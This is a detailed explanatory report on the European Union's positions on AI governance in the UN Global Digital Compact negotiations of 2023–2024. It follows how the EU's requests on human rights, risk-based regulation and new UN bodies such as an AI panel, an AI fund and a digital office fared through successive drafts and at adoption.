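# The EU's positions on AI governance in the UN Global Digital Compact negotiations

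## What is the Global Digital Compact, and how does the EU negotiate at the UN?

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among the 193 member states of the United Nations on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, as is the Declaration on Future Generations. All three texts are filed under resolution 79/1 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). The European Union took part in the talks from the consultation stage onwards. On AI, it wanted human rights and a role for non-governmental groups throughout the text, and it resisted new UN bodies that would duplicate the work of existing ones.

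The compact has five objectives. States commit to closing digital divides (gaps in access and skills between and within countries) and so speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. They also commit to widening the benefits of the digital economy, keeping the digital space open, safe and respectful of human rights, and improving the international governance of data. The fifth objective concerns AI, and its scope narrowed during the talks. In the May 2024 draft, as summarised by the SDG Knowledge Hub (2024), the aim was to govern "emerging technologies", with AI as one example. By September, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the aim was to enhance the international governance of AI in particular.

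No government treats the compact as law. Two weeks after the adoption, the American delegate told the Assembly that, in Washington's view, neither the Pact nor the compact changed any state's legal rights or duties, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). On the day of the adoption, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". But a General Assembly resolution can instruct the UN's own staff and set up UN bodies, so the compact had more force within the UN. At the adoption, a UN official made a statement on what the texts would cost, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). He gave no figure for the paragraphs that create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, because states had not yet settled how either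 would work.

### From a 2021 proposal to the final text

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a digital compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Summit of the Future in resolution 76/307 of 8 September 2022, which required a Pact "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations" (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024, *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment*). Russia invoked this requirement two years later.

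Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, run UN negotiations of this kind and write the drafts. Rwanda and Sweden took on the role in October 2022 and spent 2023 collecting views. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* lists the stages. A public consultation ran until 30 April 2023, and between March and June the co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions, one of them on AI and other emerging technologies. Guterres published a policy brief with his suggestions in May, and in September the co-facilitators issued a paper on what they had heard. They reported that the compact should not duplicate existing forums, but also that participants saw gaps those forums did not fill, and most of the later argument about AI bodies concerned these two findings.

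In October 2023 Zambia replaced Rwanda, and Sweden stayed on. The new pair, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, published an outline in February 2024, took written comments until 8 March and issued the zero draft, the first negotiating text, on 1 April. After a first reading on 2 and 3 May, they sent out a revised version, Rev 1, on 15 May. Further meetings followed on 6–7 and 20–21 June, and by the end of August the text had reached Rev 4.

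At each round, delegations spoke and sent in comments, and the co-facilitators then decided what to change. This gives the co-facilitators a good deal of power, and Russia resented it. Vershinin complained that delegations had never sat at one table and negotiated the Pact paragraph by paragraph. Mexico's delegate answered that there had been many rounds of negotiation. Both statements can be true. The SDG Knowledge Hub reported that the June meetings on the compact went through the draft section by section, but states can comment on a text in this way without bargaining over each line.

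Negotiators sought agreement through the silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects, or "breaks silence", by a deadline. The procedure favours the draft, since a government that dislikes a paragraph has to decide whether to hold up everyone else over it. But one determined state can also reopen a text that nearly all the others would accept. More than ten states broke silence on the compact before the Summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, which mentions cross-border data flows and the military use of technology among the points of dispute. The president of the General Assembly presented the final versions of the Pact and both annexes only on the eve of the Summit.

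### Who should govern digital technology

The negotiations involved an older disagreement over whether governance should be intergovernmental or multistakeholder. In intergovernmental governance, only states negotiate and decide, as they do in the General Assembly, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers, academics and civil society. The internet is the usual example of multistakeholder governance, because engineers and companies participate in their own right in the bodies that do much of the work on its protocols and standards.

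The UN has used both approaches since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in 2003 and 2005. The General Assembly endorsed the summit in resolution 56/183 of December 2001, according to *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The summit's follow-up process included the creation of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy that is open to all the groups just named. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), whose members are governments, was given the task of reviewing the follow-up. A twenty-year review of the whole process was due in 2025, a year after the Summit of the Future.

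The compact entered a field that already had institutions, so every proposal for a new one raised the question of what would happen to the old ones. In his 2023 policy brief, Guterres had suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the compact. The co-facilitators' zero draft relied heavily on existing institutions. It committed to building on the WSIS process, invited the CSTD to consider how it could contribute, and reaffirmed the IGF's role. It also recommended a new office on digital technology in the UN Secretariat in New York. The EU argued against duplicating WSIS, the IGF and the CSTD, which were already doing some of the work, in the IGF's case with non-governmental groups taking part.

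The other main parties had different priorities. The G77, the bloc through which most developing countries negotiate at the UN, was joined by China and put development first. Cuba, a G77 member, told the Assembly in October 2024 that developing countries could not be left out of the AI revolution. China, speaking for itself at the same meeting, wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and objected to any "small circle" of countries monopolising it. The United States favoured human rights language and multistakeholder participation, and opposed a new UN office on AI. Russia wanted states to keep control of decisions, and disliked the provisions on non-governmental organisations and on the UN's human rights office.

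### How the EU takes part

The EU is an observer in the UN General Assembly, not a UN member, so it can speak but not vote. Its 27 member states are all full members, each with a vote. They negotiated the compact from a common position, which the EU's delegation presented on their behalf. The debate of 7 October 2024 followed the usual form. The president gave the floor to the EU "in its capacity as observer", and the EU's representative spoke for the Union and its member states. Austria spoke next and began by aligning itself with her statement. A common position still lets member states raise their own concerns, and Austria went on to express regret about the Pact's weak language on nuclear disarmament.

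The Council of the European Union's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) illustrates how the EU forms such a position. The Council is the EU institution in which national governments meet, and much of its preparatory work is done by working parties, which are committees of officials from each government. The United Nations Working Party agreed the contribution on 8 March 2023. Two days later, well before the UN consultation closed, the Council's secretariat circulated it to delegations as a single text. Its first page carries filing codes for telecoms, cyber policy, human rights, development and UN affairs, which suggests how many parts of the EU's administration had an interest in it.

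Most of the contribution restates existing EU policy for a UN audience. For each topic, from internet access to data protection, the member states set out principles, commitments and a list of "key EU documents" such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This approach makes sense for 27 governments that had already agreed to most of the content at home. It probably makes the EU less flexible, since a delegation in New York cannot easily give up a sentence that 27 governments had to approve, though the contribution was an opening statement and the EU had a year and a half of talks ahead of it. The EU was already clear about institutions in March 2023, when it called the IGF "the premier independent forum for multistakeholder input" and asked the UN's technology envoy to uphold the multistakeholder model of internet governance.

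Sweden, an EU member, co-facilitated the compact throughout. Across the Pact and its two annexes, three of the six co-facilitating states at the end were EU members (Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden), each paired with a country from Africa or the Caribbean. Co-facilitators are supposed to draft for the whole membership. Vershinin alleged that they had taken their provisions "mainly" from Western countries. Venezuela sided with him on procedure but blamed Western governments, not the drafters. Cuba and Egypt, which are not Western allies on most of these questions, thanked the co-facilitators warmly afterwards.

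### The adoption, and who stepped away from it

When the Summit opened on 22 September, Vershinin, speaking for Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, argued that the Assembly had nothing to adopt because resolution 76/307 required prior consensus and several delegations had withheld it. In case the Assembly went ahead anyway, he proposed adding a paragraph to the text. It would have barred the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", stressed that UN decisions are for governments to take, and called on the UN to avoid duplication of effort.

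The parties are a little hard to sort by their vocabulary, because they used the same warning against duplication to defend different things. The EU warned against duplication in October 2024 with the IGF and the Geneva forums in mind, the United States did so with a UN office for AI in mind, and Russia cited the UN's strained budget and the authority of states.

The Assembly never voted on the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. Under the Assembly's rules, such a motion goes to an immediate vote after two speakers on each side. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. It passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The seven against were Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria. All 27 EU members voted in favour, each casting its own vote. The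 president then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. Nobody requested a vote, so the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without one.

The figure of 143 therefore counts the states that did not want to reopen the text that morning, and is a poor measure of enthusiasm for the compact. China abstained on the motion and welcomed the compact the next day, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation noted. The compact is a General Assembly resolution and does not require ratification, so *EU signs “Global Digital Compact” at UN Summit* (Stieffatre, 2024) was wrong to say that the EU had ratified it.

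Two states, Russia and Argentina, still distanced themselves. A government that lets a UN text pass can dissociate itself from all or part of it in a statement. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024), an Argentine fact-check, explains that this has no immediate legal effect because the Pact is non-binding. Vershinin had said that without the amendment Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the compact, especially the provisions on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. Argentina's foreign minister, Diana Mondino, announced at the Summit that her country was dissociating itself. Argentina is not listed in the vote on the motion.

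Anda Bologa, writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, took Argentina's move as a sign of wider unease in the developing world and feared that others would follow. Argentina's later conduct suggests that its objections had little to do with digital policy. In its *Explicación de voto*, delivered in the Assembly's disarmament committee at the following year's session, Argentina was still dissociating itself from references to the Pact, along with references to the 2030 development goals and to gender.

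## What did the EU want the compact to say about AI, human rights and stakeholders?

The EU's main requests on AI changed little between March 2023 and July 2024. It wanted governments to regulate AI according to the risk each use poses, to apply human rights law from a system's design to its use, and to involve non-governmental groups in making policy. An early request for language on autonomous weapons does not appear in its two 2024 statements.

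### The requests

The Council of the European Union circulated a contribution in March 2023 with an AI chapter titled "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence". Much of the chapter describes the AI Act, then still a proposed EU law. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few, such as general "social scoring" of people by public authorities. High-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty was to let people know that they were dealing with a machine. Low-risk systems were covered only by voluntary codes of conduct.

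The member states expected the compact to reflect the EU's "human-centric and balanced approach", but did not ask the UN to copy these categories. The approach was to cover the whole life cycle of a technology: design, development, deployment, evaluation and use. In the chapter on human rights, the EU called for a human rights-based approach at each of these five stages and in the international bodies that set technical standards. It accepted that regulation is a job for governments, but wanted them to make policy with academics, companies, journalists, civil society and national human rights institutions.

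The EU also expected the compact to cover lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It held that people must decide whether to use lethal force, keep control of the weapons and remain accountable for the result. This went beyond the EU's own AI Act, which excludes military systems.

By early 2024 the EU had shortened its list to seven priorities. Ambassador Stavros Lambrinidis presented them in New York on 12 February in the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024), and eight non-member countries, including Moldova and Albania, aligned themselves with the statement. The first priority is a human rights-based vision for the whole compact, including support for a proposed advisory service at the UN human rights office. The next three concern connectivity and skills, sustainable development, and protection from online harm. The sixth is an open internet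 with the IGF as the main forum for its governance, and the seventh is the UN's value as a place where governments meet other stakeholders.

The EU addressed AI fifth. It asked for a "risk-based, human rights-based approach to AI's lifecycle" and now offered the AI Act, on which EU negotiators had reached a deal two months earlier, as an example of balanced regulation. It wanted cooperation in line with UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The problems it named were invasions of privacy, racial and gender discrimination, and threats to democracy and reliable information.

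Lambrinidis spoke again on 1 July, five days after the co-facilitators issued Rev 2, and his tone was firmer. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024) from that day, he regretted that the human rights references had become weaker and asked for stronger language on the advisory service. He also said that the EU could not support "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach". In his view, governments rely on engineers, companies, academics and civil society to understand digital technology, so governance had to be decentralised enough to include them.

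### What happened to them in the drafts

The table follows seven points through the zero draft, Rev 2, Rev 3 and the text the UN General Assembly adopted. The numbers refer to paragraphs. The table includes a row on data protection because the EU had presented its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model, though it had not asked for the compact to name the law.

| Point | Zero draft (April 2024) | Rev 2 (June) | Rev 3 (July) | Adopted text (September) |
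|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Absent | 48, for emerging technologies | 49, for AI | 50, for AI |
| Human rights law across the life cycle | 20: "apply" it in design, development, deployment, use and regulation | 22: "uphold" it throughout the life cycle | 22: as in Rev 2; 8(i) lists eleven stages | 22 and 8(i): as in Rev 3 |
| UNESCO Recommendation and OECD Principles | 43: "commit to adhere" to UNESCO's text; 35(a): OECD on privacy only | 50: "taking into account" UNESCO's text; no OECD | 51: as in Rev 2 | 52: as in Rev 2 |
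| UN human rights office's advisory service | 22: request for a proposal to set up a new service | 24: "take note" of ongoing efforts, within existing resources | 24: "acknowledge" ongoing efforts, within existing and voluntary resources | 24: as in Rev 3 |
| Multistakeholder AI governance | 47: yes, with a "central" UN role | 52: yes, with a "critical" UN role | 53: yes, with an "important" UN role | 54: as in Rev 3 |
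| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 35(b): named as a framework to draw on | 38: no mention | 38: no mention | 39: no mention |
| Military AI | 49(b)(ii): AI safety standards are "non-military" | 49: AI efforts "in the non-military domain" | 4: whole compact limited to the non-military domain | 4: as in Rev 3 |

Several of these changes date from Rev 1, in May. The copy published by Digital Watch contains the first mention of a "risk-based approach", which stayed in every later draft. This is the EU's clearest gain in wording, but the compact contains no risk categories, banned uses or duties for high-risk systems, so a government with hardly any rules on AI could describe its approach as risk-based. The sentence that mentions the risk-based approach also met a demand from developing countries by providing for the "full and equal" participation of all countries ("representation" from Rev 2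 onwards). The co-facilitators added the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in Rev 2.

The UNESCO reference, by contrast, became weaker after the zero draft. That draft would have committed states to adhere to the Recommendation, more than the EU had asked for in February. Rev 1 listed the Recommendation as one of several "voluntary instruments", and Rev 2 described it as a framework that states take into account. None of the four texts in the table mentions the OECD's AI Principles. The zero draft published by Digital Watch refers to the OECD only as a source of guidelines on privacy.

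The co-facilitators had removed that reference by Rev 1, along with those to the GDPR and the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which the zero draft had named together. They therefore seem to have removed regional and rich-country frameworks in general, rather than singling out the EU's law. They kept some of the substance, since states still commit to "legally mandated protections for data privacy".

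On human rights, the EU's complaint about Rev 2 was only partly fair. Some of the wording did get weaker. States committed to "apply" human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies in Rev 1, but to "uphold" it in Rev 2. Rev 1 called on companies to apply human rights law, while Rev 2 called on them only to respect human rights. The AI section also lost a passage requiring good practice on AI safety to comply with human rights law. But Rev 2 added commitments by states to set up oversight and ways for people to obtain a remedy when technology violates their rights, and not to restrict the flow of information in breach of international law.

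The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) kept the life-cycle wording. Paragraph 8(i) lists eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, where the EU had named five. The longer list matches one in General Assembly resolution 78/265 on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, so the EU can hardly take credit for it. The list is also part of a promise of a "responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach", which is looser than the promise on human rights law in paragraph 22.

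The proposed advisory service fared worse. It would have let governments, companies and others ask the UN human rights office for practical guidance, for example on whether a planned use of technology would violate people's rights. In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General to propose a new service for the General Assembly to consider. In Rev 1, they supported his call for one, with voluntary funding. In Rev 2, they only took note of the office's "ongoing efforts", and in UN usage taking note implies neither approval nor disapproval. The office would also have had to pay for the service out of its existing budget.

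Rev 3 came ten days after Lambrinidis asked for stronger language and was a little better from the EU's point of view. States now "acknowledge" the work, and the office may use voluntary contributions for it. The second change probably matters more, because willing governments can pay for the service without a further decision by the Assembly. It is hard to tell whether the EU's request led to these changes, since other delegations were commenting on the same paragraph.

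The text included a commitment to multistakeholder AI governance throughout the negotiations, but the description of the UN's role changed from "central" to "vital" (in Rev 1), then "critical" and finally "important". The change suited both the United States and the EU, which did not want governance concentrated in New York. The wording is still very general, and the influence of non-governmental groups would depend on the design of the new AI panel and dialogue.

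### Military AI

None of the weapons request made it into the compact. The zero draft already confined its work on AI safety standards to "non-military" AI. Rev 2 had four references to the non-military domain, three about cybersecurity and one about AI. In Rev 3 the co-facilitators replaced these with a single phrase in paragraph 4 that limits all of the compact's objectives, principles and commitments to "the non-military domain". They also removed international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, from the compact's list of legal foundations in paragraph 5.

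Nobody defined the phrase. After Alexander (2024) circulated Rev 4 on a mailing list about the WSIS review, another subscriber asked whether governments could now set aside the compact's principles in military matters, and whether that would include national security or the use of force against civil unrest. The questions are reasonable because police, intelligence agencies and armies often use the same surveillance tools. Nothing in the compact answers them, although human rights treaties still bind the states that ratified them.

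The EU may not have minded the exclusion much, since it could pursue the subject elsewhere. The Pact for the Future itself deals with autonomous weapons in its chapter on peace and security, and states were holding separate talks on these weapons in Geneva. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a digest by the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, reports that a round of those talks at the end of August made no progress. In that round, ten states, including EU members Estonia and Poland, proposed a draft that would tie the use of such weapons to humanitarian law.

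### Why other governments resisted

The G77 and China disagreed with the EU about which priorities should come first. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, many G77 countries see new technology mainly as a route to economic growth and care most about internet access and poverty reduction. The EU presented human rights, innovation and sustainability as one package and preferred not to make development the central concern. China linked human rights to development, which won it support from the G77.

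The dispute is visible in paragraph 3, on human oversight of technology. In Rev 2, oversight was to work "in ways that put sustainable development at the centre", as the G77 had wanted, with human rights second. The EU pushed back, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and in Rev 3 the wording became a compromise that states later adopted, under which oversight should "advance sustainable development and the full enjoyment of human rights". Of all the changes to the principles, this one has the best evidence that the EU caused it.

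The EU did less well on the "right to development". The term is absent from the zero draft's paragraph on human rights but appears in Rev 2 and the adopted text. The EU regarded it as undefined and as a way to dilute existing rights. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the EU worried that an authoritarian government could call a ban on sales of surveillance technology an attack on its development, claiming it needed the equipment to fight terrorism or crime. The worry is plausible, but the General Assembly had proclaimed the right in a 1986 declaration, and developing countries had reason to expect a place for it in a text about digital divides.

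The other disagreement was about who decides. The EU tried to limit references to multilateral (intergovernmental) cooperation because it feared they would help states that want top-down control of the internet. The G77 and China based their position on state sovereignty. Some governments in the group do want that control, but a more sympathetic reason for the position is that a poor country with no large technology firms and few specialists to send abroad has an equal vote in the General Assembly. It may well have less influence in a multistakeholder forum, where companies and well-funded organisations can send many people.

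The objections to Rev 4 at the end of August were narrower. The co-facilitators released it on 28 August and gave states until 3 p.m. New York time the next day to object. DENIC reports that Russia and several G77 members, including India, Eritrea and Iran, broke silence, mainly criticising the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. India and Iran have both cut off internet access during unrest, so a promise to refrain from shutdowns would have applied to their own conduct. Russia's objection fits its later complaint at the Summit about the role of the UN human rights office.

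These governments were objecting to a draft that the co-facilitators had already softened. Rev 3 required any restriction on internet access to meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by a research group on internet policy, found that Rev 4 had replaced this test with a requirement to follow national legislation that complies with international law. The compact adopted in September still commits states to refrain from shutdowns, but it does not restore the four principles. It keeps the Rev 3 paragraphs on human rights law across the life cycle and on the advisory service unchanged.

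### Civil society's complaints

Many non-governmental groups thought the text was too weak, and their criticism overlapped with the EU's. On 19 July, 37 organisations and individuals, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, published ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They wrote that Rev 3 did not refer to states' duties under human rights law firmly or consistently enough. They cited the paragraph on surveillance and encryption, which requires compliance only with "international law". They also regretted the weaker language on the advisory service and noted that the AI section had lost its only reference to gender equality.

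The signatories also asked states and companies to stop using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, a request the EU had not made in its 2024 statements. They cited the UN human rights chief's call for a moratorium or ban on such AI tools. The idea resembles the banned category in the AI Act, but no version of it reached the compact. Their complaint that Rev 3 was inconsistent about the life cycle is less convincing, because paragraph 8(i) lists all the stages.

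The brief's strongest argument is about procedure. The co-facilitators had published every earlier draft but sent Rev 3 only to governments. Paragraph 65 nevertheless invited companies, academics and civil society to endorse the result, and the signatories asked how anyone could endorse a text "negotiated only among States". In a more diplomatic letter of 19 August, the Internet Governance Forum (2024) supported much of Rev 3 but called the way the process worked "challenging for all stakeholders".

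The EU was asking for multistakeholder governance in talks that had excluded most stakeholders. The first open consultation since May took place on 22 August, and DNSRF describes it as a series of two-minute statements with no real debate. Rev 4 came out six days later and, by Kleinwächter's account, differed only slightly from Rev 3.

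## Which new UN bodies for AI did the EU resist, and which did it accept?

The zero draft of April 2024 proposed five new UN bodies or processes relevant to AI: a scientific panel, a global dialogue, an AI fund, a digital office in the UN Secretariat, and a process for agreeing standards on data. The EU was open to the panel from the start. It objected to the fund and to a framework on data that governments would negotiate among themselves. Its statements of 17 April and 1 July 2024 mention neither the dialogue nor the office, so its view of those two can only be inferred.

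The European Union's *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024), delivered in April at the CSTD's annual session in Geneva, opposed as a general principle new entities and processes that "duplicate or erode existing ones". The EU preferred to coordinate the existing ones, adapt them if necessary, and give the CSTD, the IGF and the WSIS Forum (an annual meeting that ITU hosts) a strong role in following up the compact. On the AI proposals, it mostly asked what they would add, whether they were feasible and what they would cost the UN, but it was willing to discuss options for a panel.

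By then the co-facilitators had left out Guterres's proposed Digital Cooperation Forum, which overlapped with the IGF more obviously than anything in the zero draft did. ICANN (2024), which coordinates the internet's domain names, took the omission as evidence that the co-facilitators had listened to the technical community.

The EU did not apply its principle evenly. On 1 July it asked for stronger language on the human rights advisory service, which would also have been new and needed money. The EU therefore did not object to every new UN body. It seems to have cared at least as much about who would run a new body and what it was for as about overlap.

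### How the proposals changed

The table compares the EU's recorded views with the wording of four texts. General Assembly sessions begin each September, the 79th in 2024 and the 81st in 2026.

| Proposal | EU's recorded view | Zero draft (April 2024) | Rev 2 (June) | Rev 3 (July) | Adopted text (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Open to discussing it (17 April and 1 July) | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Annual reports | No reporting schedule | As in Rev 3, with "Independent" now in the panel's name |
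| Global dialogue | Not mentioned | Annual, with experts from inside and outside government | Annual, among member states, with input from others | No longer "annual"; open to all stakeholders; alongside existing UN meetings | As in Rev 3 |
| AI fund | Against (1 July) | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | A fund, but no sum | An invitation to develop financing options | A request for voluntary financing options that take the fund idea into account |
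| Digital office | Not mentioned | Recommendation that the General Assembly establish it | Commitment to establish it | Request for a proposal | As in Rev 3 |
| Data governance | Against an intergovernmental framework (1 July) | Two UN commissions convene a process to agree standards | General Assembly process to start by the 81st session | CSTD working group | As in Rev 3 |

The table leaves out Rev 1, where some of the proposals took a different turn.

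### The panel and the dialogue

The EU was open to the panel, but the panel's remit ended up narrower than first proposed. Under the zero draft, the panel would help develop common definitions of AI and common methods of assessing it. In Rev 1, the co-facilitators extended the remit to all emerging technologies and added measures to reduce risks. In Rev 2, they limited it to AI again and removed the work on definitions and methods. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) also notes a smaller change, from promoting "scientific consensus" on AI to promoting "scientific understanding". The earlier wording was more ambitious because a government may find it awkward to contradict a consensus that the UN has endorsed.

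It is unclear which version of the panel the EU preferred. On 1 July, Lambrinidis still referred to a panel on "AI and emerging technologies", its title in Rev 1, though he said the EU had not finished analysing Rev 2. Some people in Europe questioned whether the UN needed a panel at all. EuroDIG (2024), a European counterpart of the IGF, asked participants about this in a June consultation, given how many AI initiatives already existed.

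The dialogue changed more than the panel did. The zero draft listed civil society, academics, engineers and companies as participants, along with government AI safety institutes. In Rev 1, the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group" of government experts, which other groups could only support from outside. The dialogue returned in Rev 2 as a meeting of member states, and in Rev 3 it again involved "governments and all relevant stakeholders".

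The EU wanted this from digital governance in general, but so did other governments and many non-governmental groups. The decision to hold the dialogue alongside other UN meetings also fits the EU's preference for existing structures, but that idea dates from Rev 1. In Rev 2 this was optional, with ITU's AI for Good summit as one possible venue. Rev 3 made it compulsory and no longer named the summit.

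Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, compared the two drafts and concluded that every change to the AI bodies in Rev 3 made the commitments less precise or narrower, and so harder to put into practice. He is right about the changes to the panel's reports and the dialogue's frequency. He is less convincing on the dialogue's participants, because Rev 3 gave non-governmental groups a place in the meeting, whereas Rev 2 only let them submit their views.

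### The AI fund

The EU objected most plainly to the fund. According to the zero draft, the fund would use voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for data sets, computing capacity, training and AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals. In a speech on 1 July, Lambrinidis said the EU still did not understand what the fund would add and feared that it would "divert already scarce financial resources from existing instruments". Earlier in the speech, he had described the EU's own aid and investment, a growing share of which goes to digital infrastructure. The EU probably preferred to keep spending through channels it knew and controlled.

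Other delegations had similar doubts. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated record of the meeting on 5 April, reports interest in the fund but also requests for more information on its added value and cost.

At that meeting Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, called the draft's AI proposals "a good basis" and wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. Its main concern was that developing countries would struggle to meet the compact's targets without training, technology and other support, and it wanted the compact to include that support under every objective. This concern is the best argument for a fund, because the compact asks poor countries to build AI skills and institutions, and without dedicated money they would depend on whatever donors chose to finance.

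Divided evenly among the G77's 134 members, $100 million comes to about $750,000 each, which does not buy much computing capacity. The EU's fear of diversion therefore looks somewhat exaggerated, particularly as some of the money was to come from companies and philanthropists. Its better argument was the cost of running another fund when the UN already had some. In the adopted text, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, states mention one of these, the "Digital Window" of the Joint SDG Fund, as a way to pay for the compact. The zero draft already mentioned this fund, so the EU cannot take credit for its inclusion.

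The co-facilitators removed the sum in Rev 2 and the fund itself in Rev 3, where states only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". The final text partly restored the idea. According to *Global Digital Compact* (Narayanan, 2025), a policy brief for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, states request voluntary financing options for building AI capacity and ask the Secretary-General to take into account a recommendation for a Global Fund on AI. That recommendation came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts Guterres had appointed.

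The compact therefore does not create a fund, which suits the EU. But the Secretary-General had to present options to the General Assembly during its 79th session, and the G77 could then bring up the fund again.

### The digital office

On 5 April, Milambo, the Zambian co-facilitator, presented the office as a remedy for duplication among the many UN agencies working on digital technology, since it could coordinate them and serve as a "one-stop shop" for tracking the compact. Opponents saw the office itself as duplication. Narayanan found strong opposition to new bodies in general, and the strongest to this one, with doubts about its necessity, its mandate and its overlap with ITU. She attributes the resistance to new bodies to developed countries as a group.

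The EU may well have shared these doubts, but its two statements do not show it. Its refusal on 1 July to support "centralized multilateral structures" is weak evidence, because an office that coordinates UN staff does not necessarily govern anything. In the same speech Lambrinidis welcomed Rev 2's new language on the proposed bodies, even though Rev 2 was firmer than Rev 1 on the office. States had only requested a proposal for an office in Rev 1, but in Rev 2 they committed to establishing a "lean" one.

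Rev 3 went back to requesting a proposal. The co-facilitators also removed the office's role as a "focal point" for governments and other groups, and asked for details on how its mandate would be renewed. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, recommended in its *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) deleting the paragraph and relying on WSIS, the CSTD and the IGF instead.

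The softer wording made little difference, because much of the role that the co-facilitators had deleted in July came back within six months. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/258 on 24 December 2024, and on 1 January 2025 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stayed on as its head. According to Narayanan, the office supports the follow-up to the compact, advises senior UN officials and acts as the UN's focal point for digital cooperation. The advisory body had recommended a different body, an AI office in the Secretariat, which the compact does not include.

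### Data governance

Data is on this list because AI systems depend on it, and because a UN framework could have competed with the EU's own data protection law. The zero draft only invited the CSTD and the UN Statistical Commission to convene an "intergovernmental" and "multistakeholder" process to agree definitions and standards. Rev 1 went much further. The General Assembly would begin work during its 79th session on a "framework for international data governance", aiming for consensus by 2030 on principles, common standards and criteria for data flows.

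In Rev 2 the co-facilitators postponed the start to the 81st session at the latest, replaced "framework" with "arrangements" and tied the work to a dialogue already under way in the CSTD. Lambrinidis thanked them for the link to the CSTD and said that the EU could not support "an intergovernmental framework in that critical space". Rev 3 replaced the General Assembly process with a CSTD working group, which would hold a multistakeholder dialogue and report to the Assembly by the 81st session.

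Of the five proposals, this one moved closest to the EU's stated position. The change came soon after the EU stated that position, which suggests EU influence but does not prove it, since Western governments in general disliked the new processes. The G77, which had called data governance a priority, still gained something, because states agreed to continue discussions in the UN after the working group reports.

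The EU's preference for the CSTD fits a little awkwardly with its multistakeholder argument. The commission's 43 members are all governments, and the move shifted the subject from a body where every country has a seat to one where most do not. The Internet Society raised part of this problem when it asked for non-governmental members in the working group itself, because Rev 3 guaranteed their inclusion only in the dialogue.

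### Who broke silence on Rev 3

The co-facilitators sent Rev 3 to governments on 12 July under the silence procedure. ICANN and ECNL both give the deadline as 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) gives 17 July, probably by mistake. Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, told a mailing list that states had broken silence 45 minutes after the 16 July deadline.

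Disspain's list of objectors included the G77, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and "EC". A subscriber wondered whether "EC" meant the European Commission or Ecuador, but Surasky and DENIC both name the EU, so there is little doubt that it objected.

It is harder to establish what the EU objected to. A later message to the same list identified disputed paragraphs on internet governance, shutdowns, WSIS and the IGF, but not which governments disputed them. Surasky's list of reopened topics also includes the AI paragraphs, including those on the panel and dialogue, and the follow-up section, which covered the office. In DENIC's digest, Kleinwächter reports criticism "from a Western perspective" of new institutions and processes on data, AI and follow-up, and of weak support for the IGF. This criticism resembles the EU's statements, but five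 other Western governments had also objected, and he does not say who made which complaint.

The G77 presumably had other reasons, because Rev 3 had just removed the fund. Surasky also reports disagreements within the G77 and China, so the group may not have been united in its objections.

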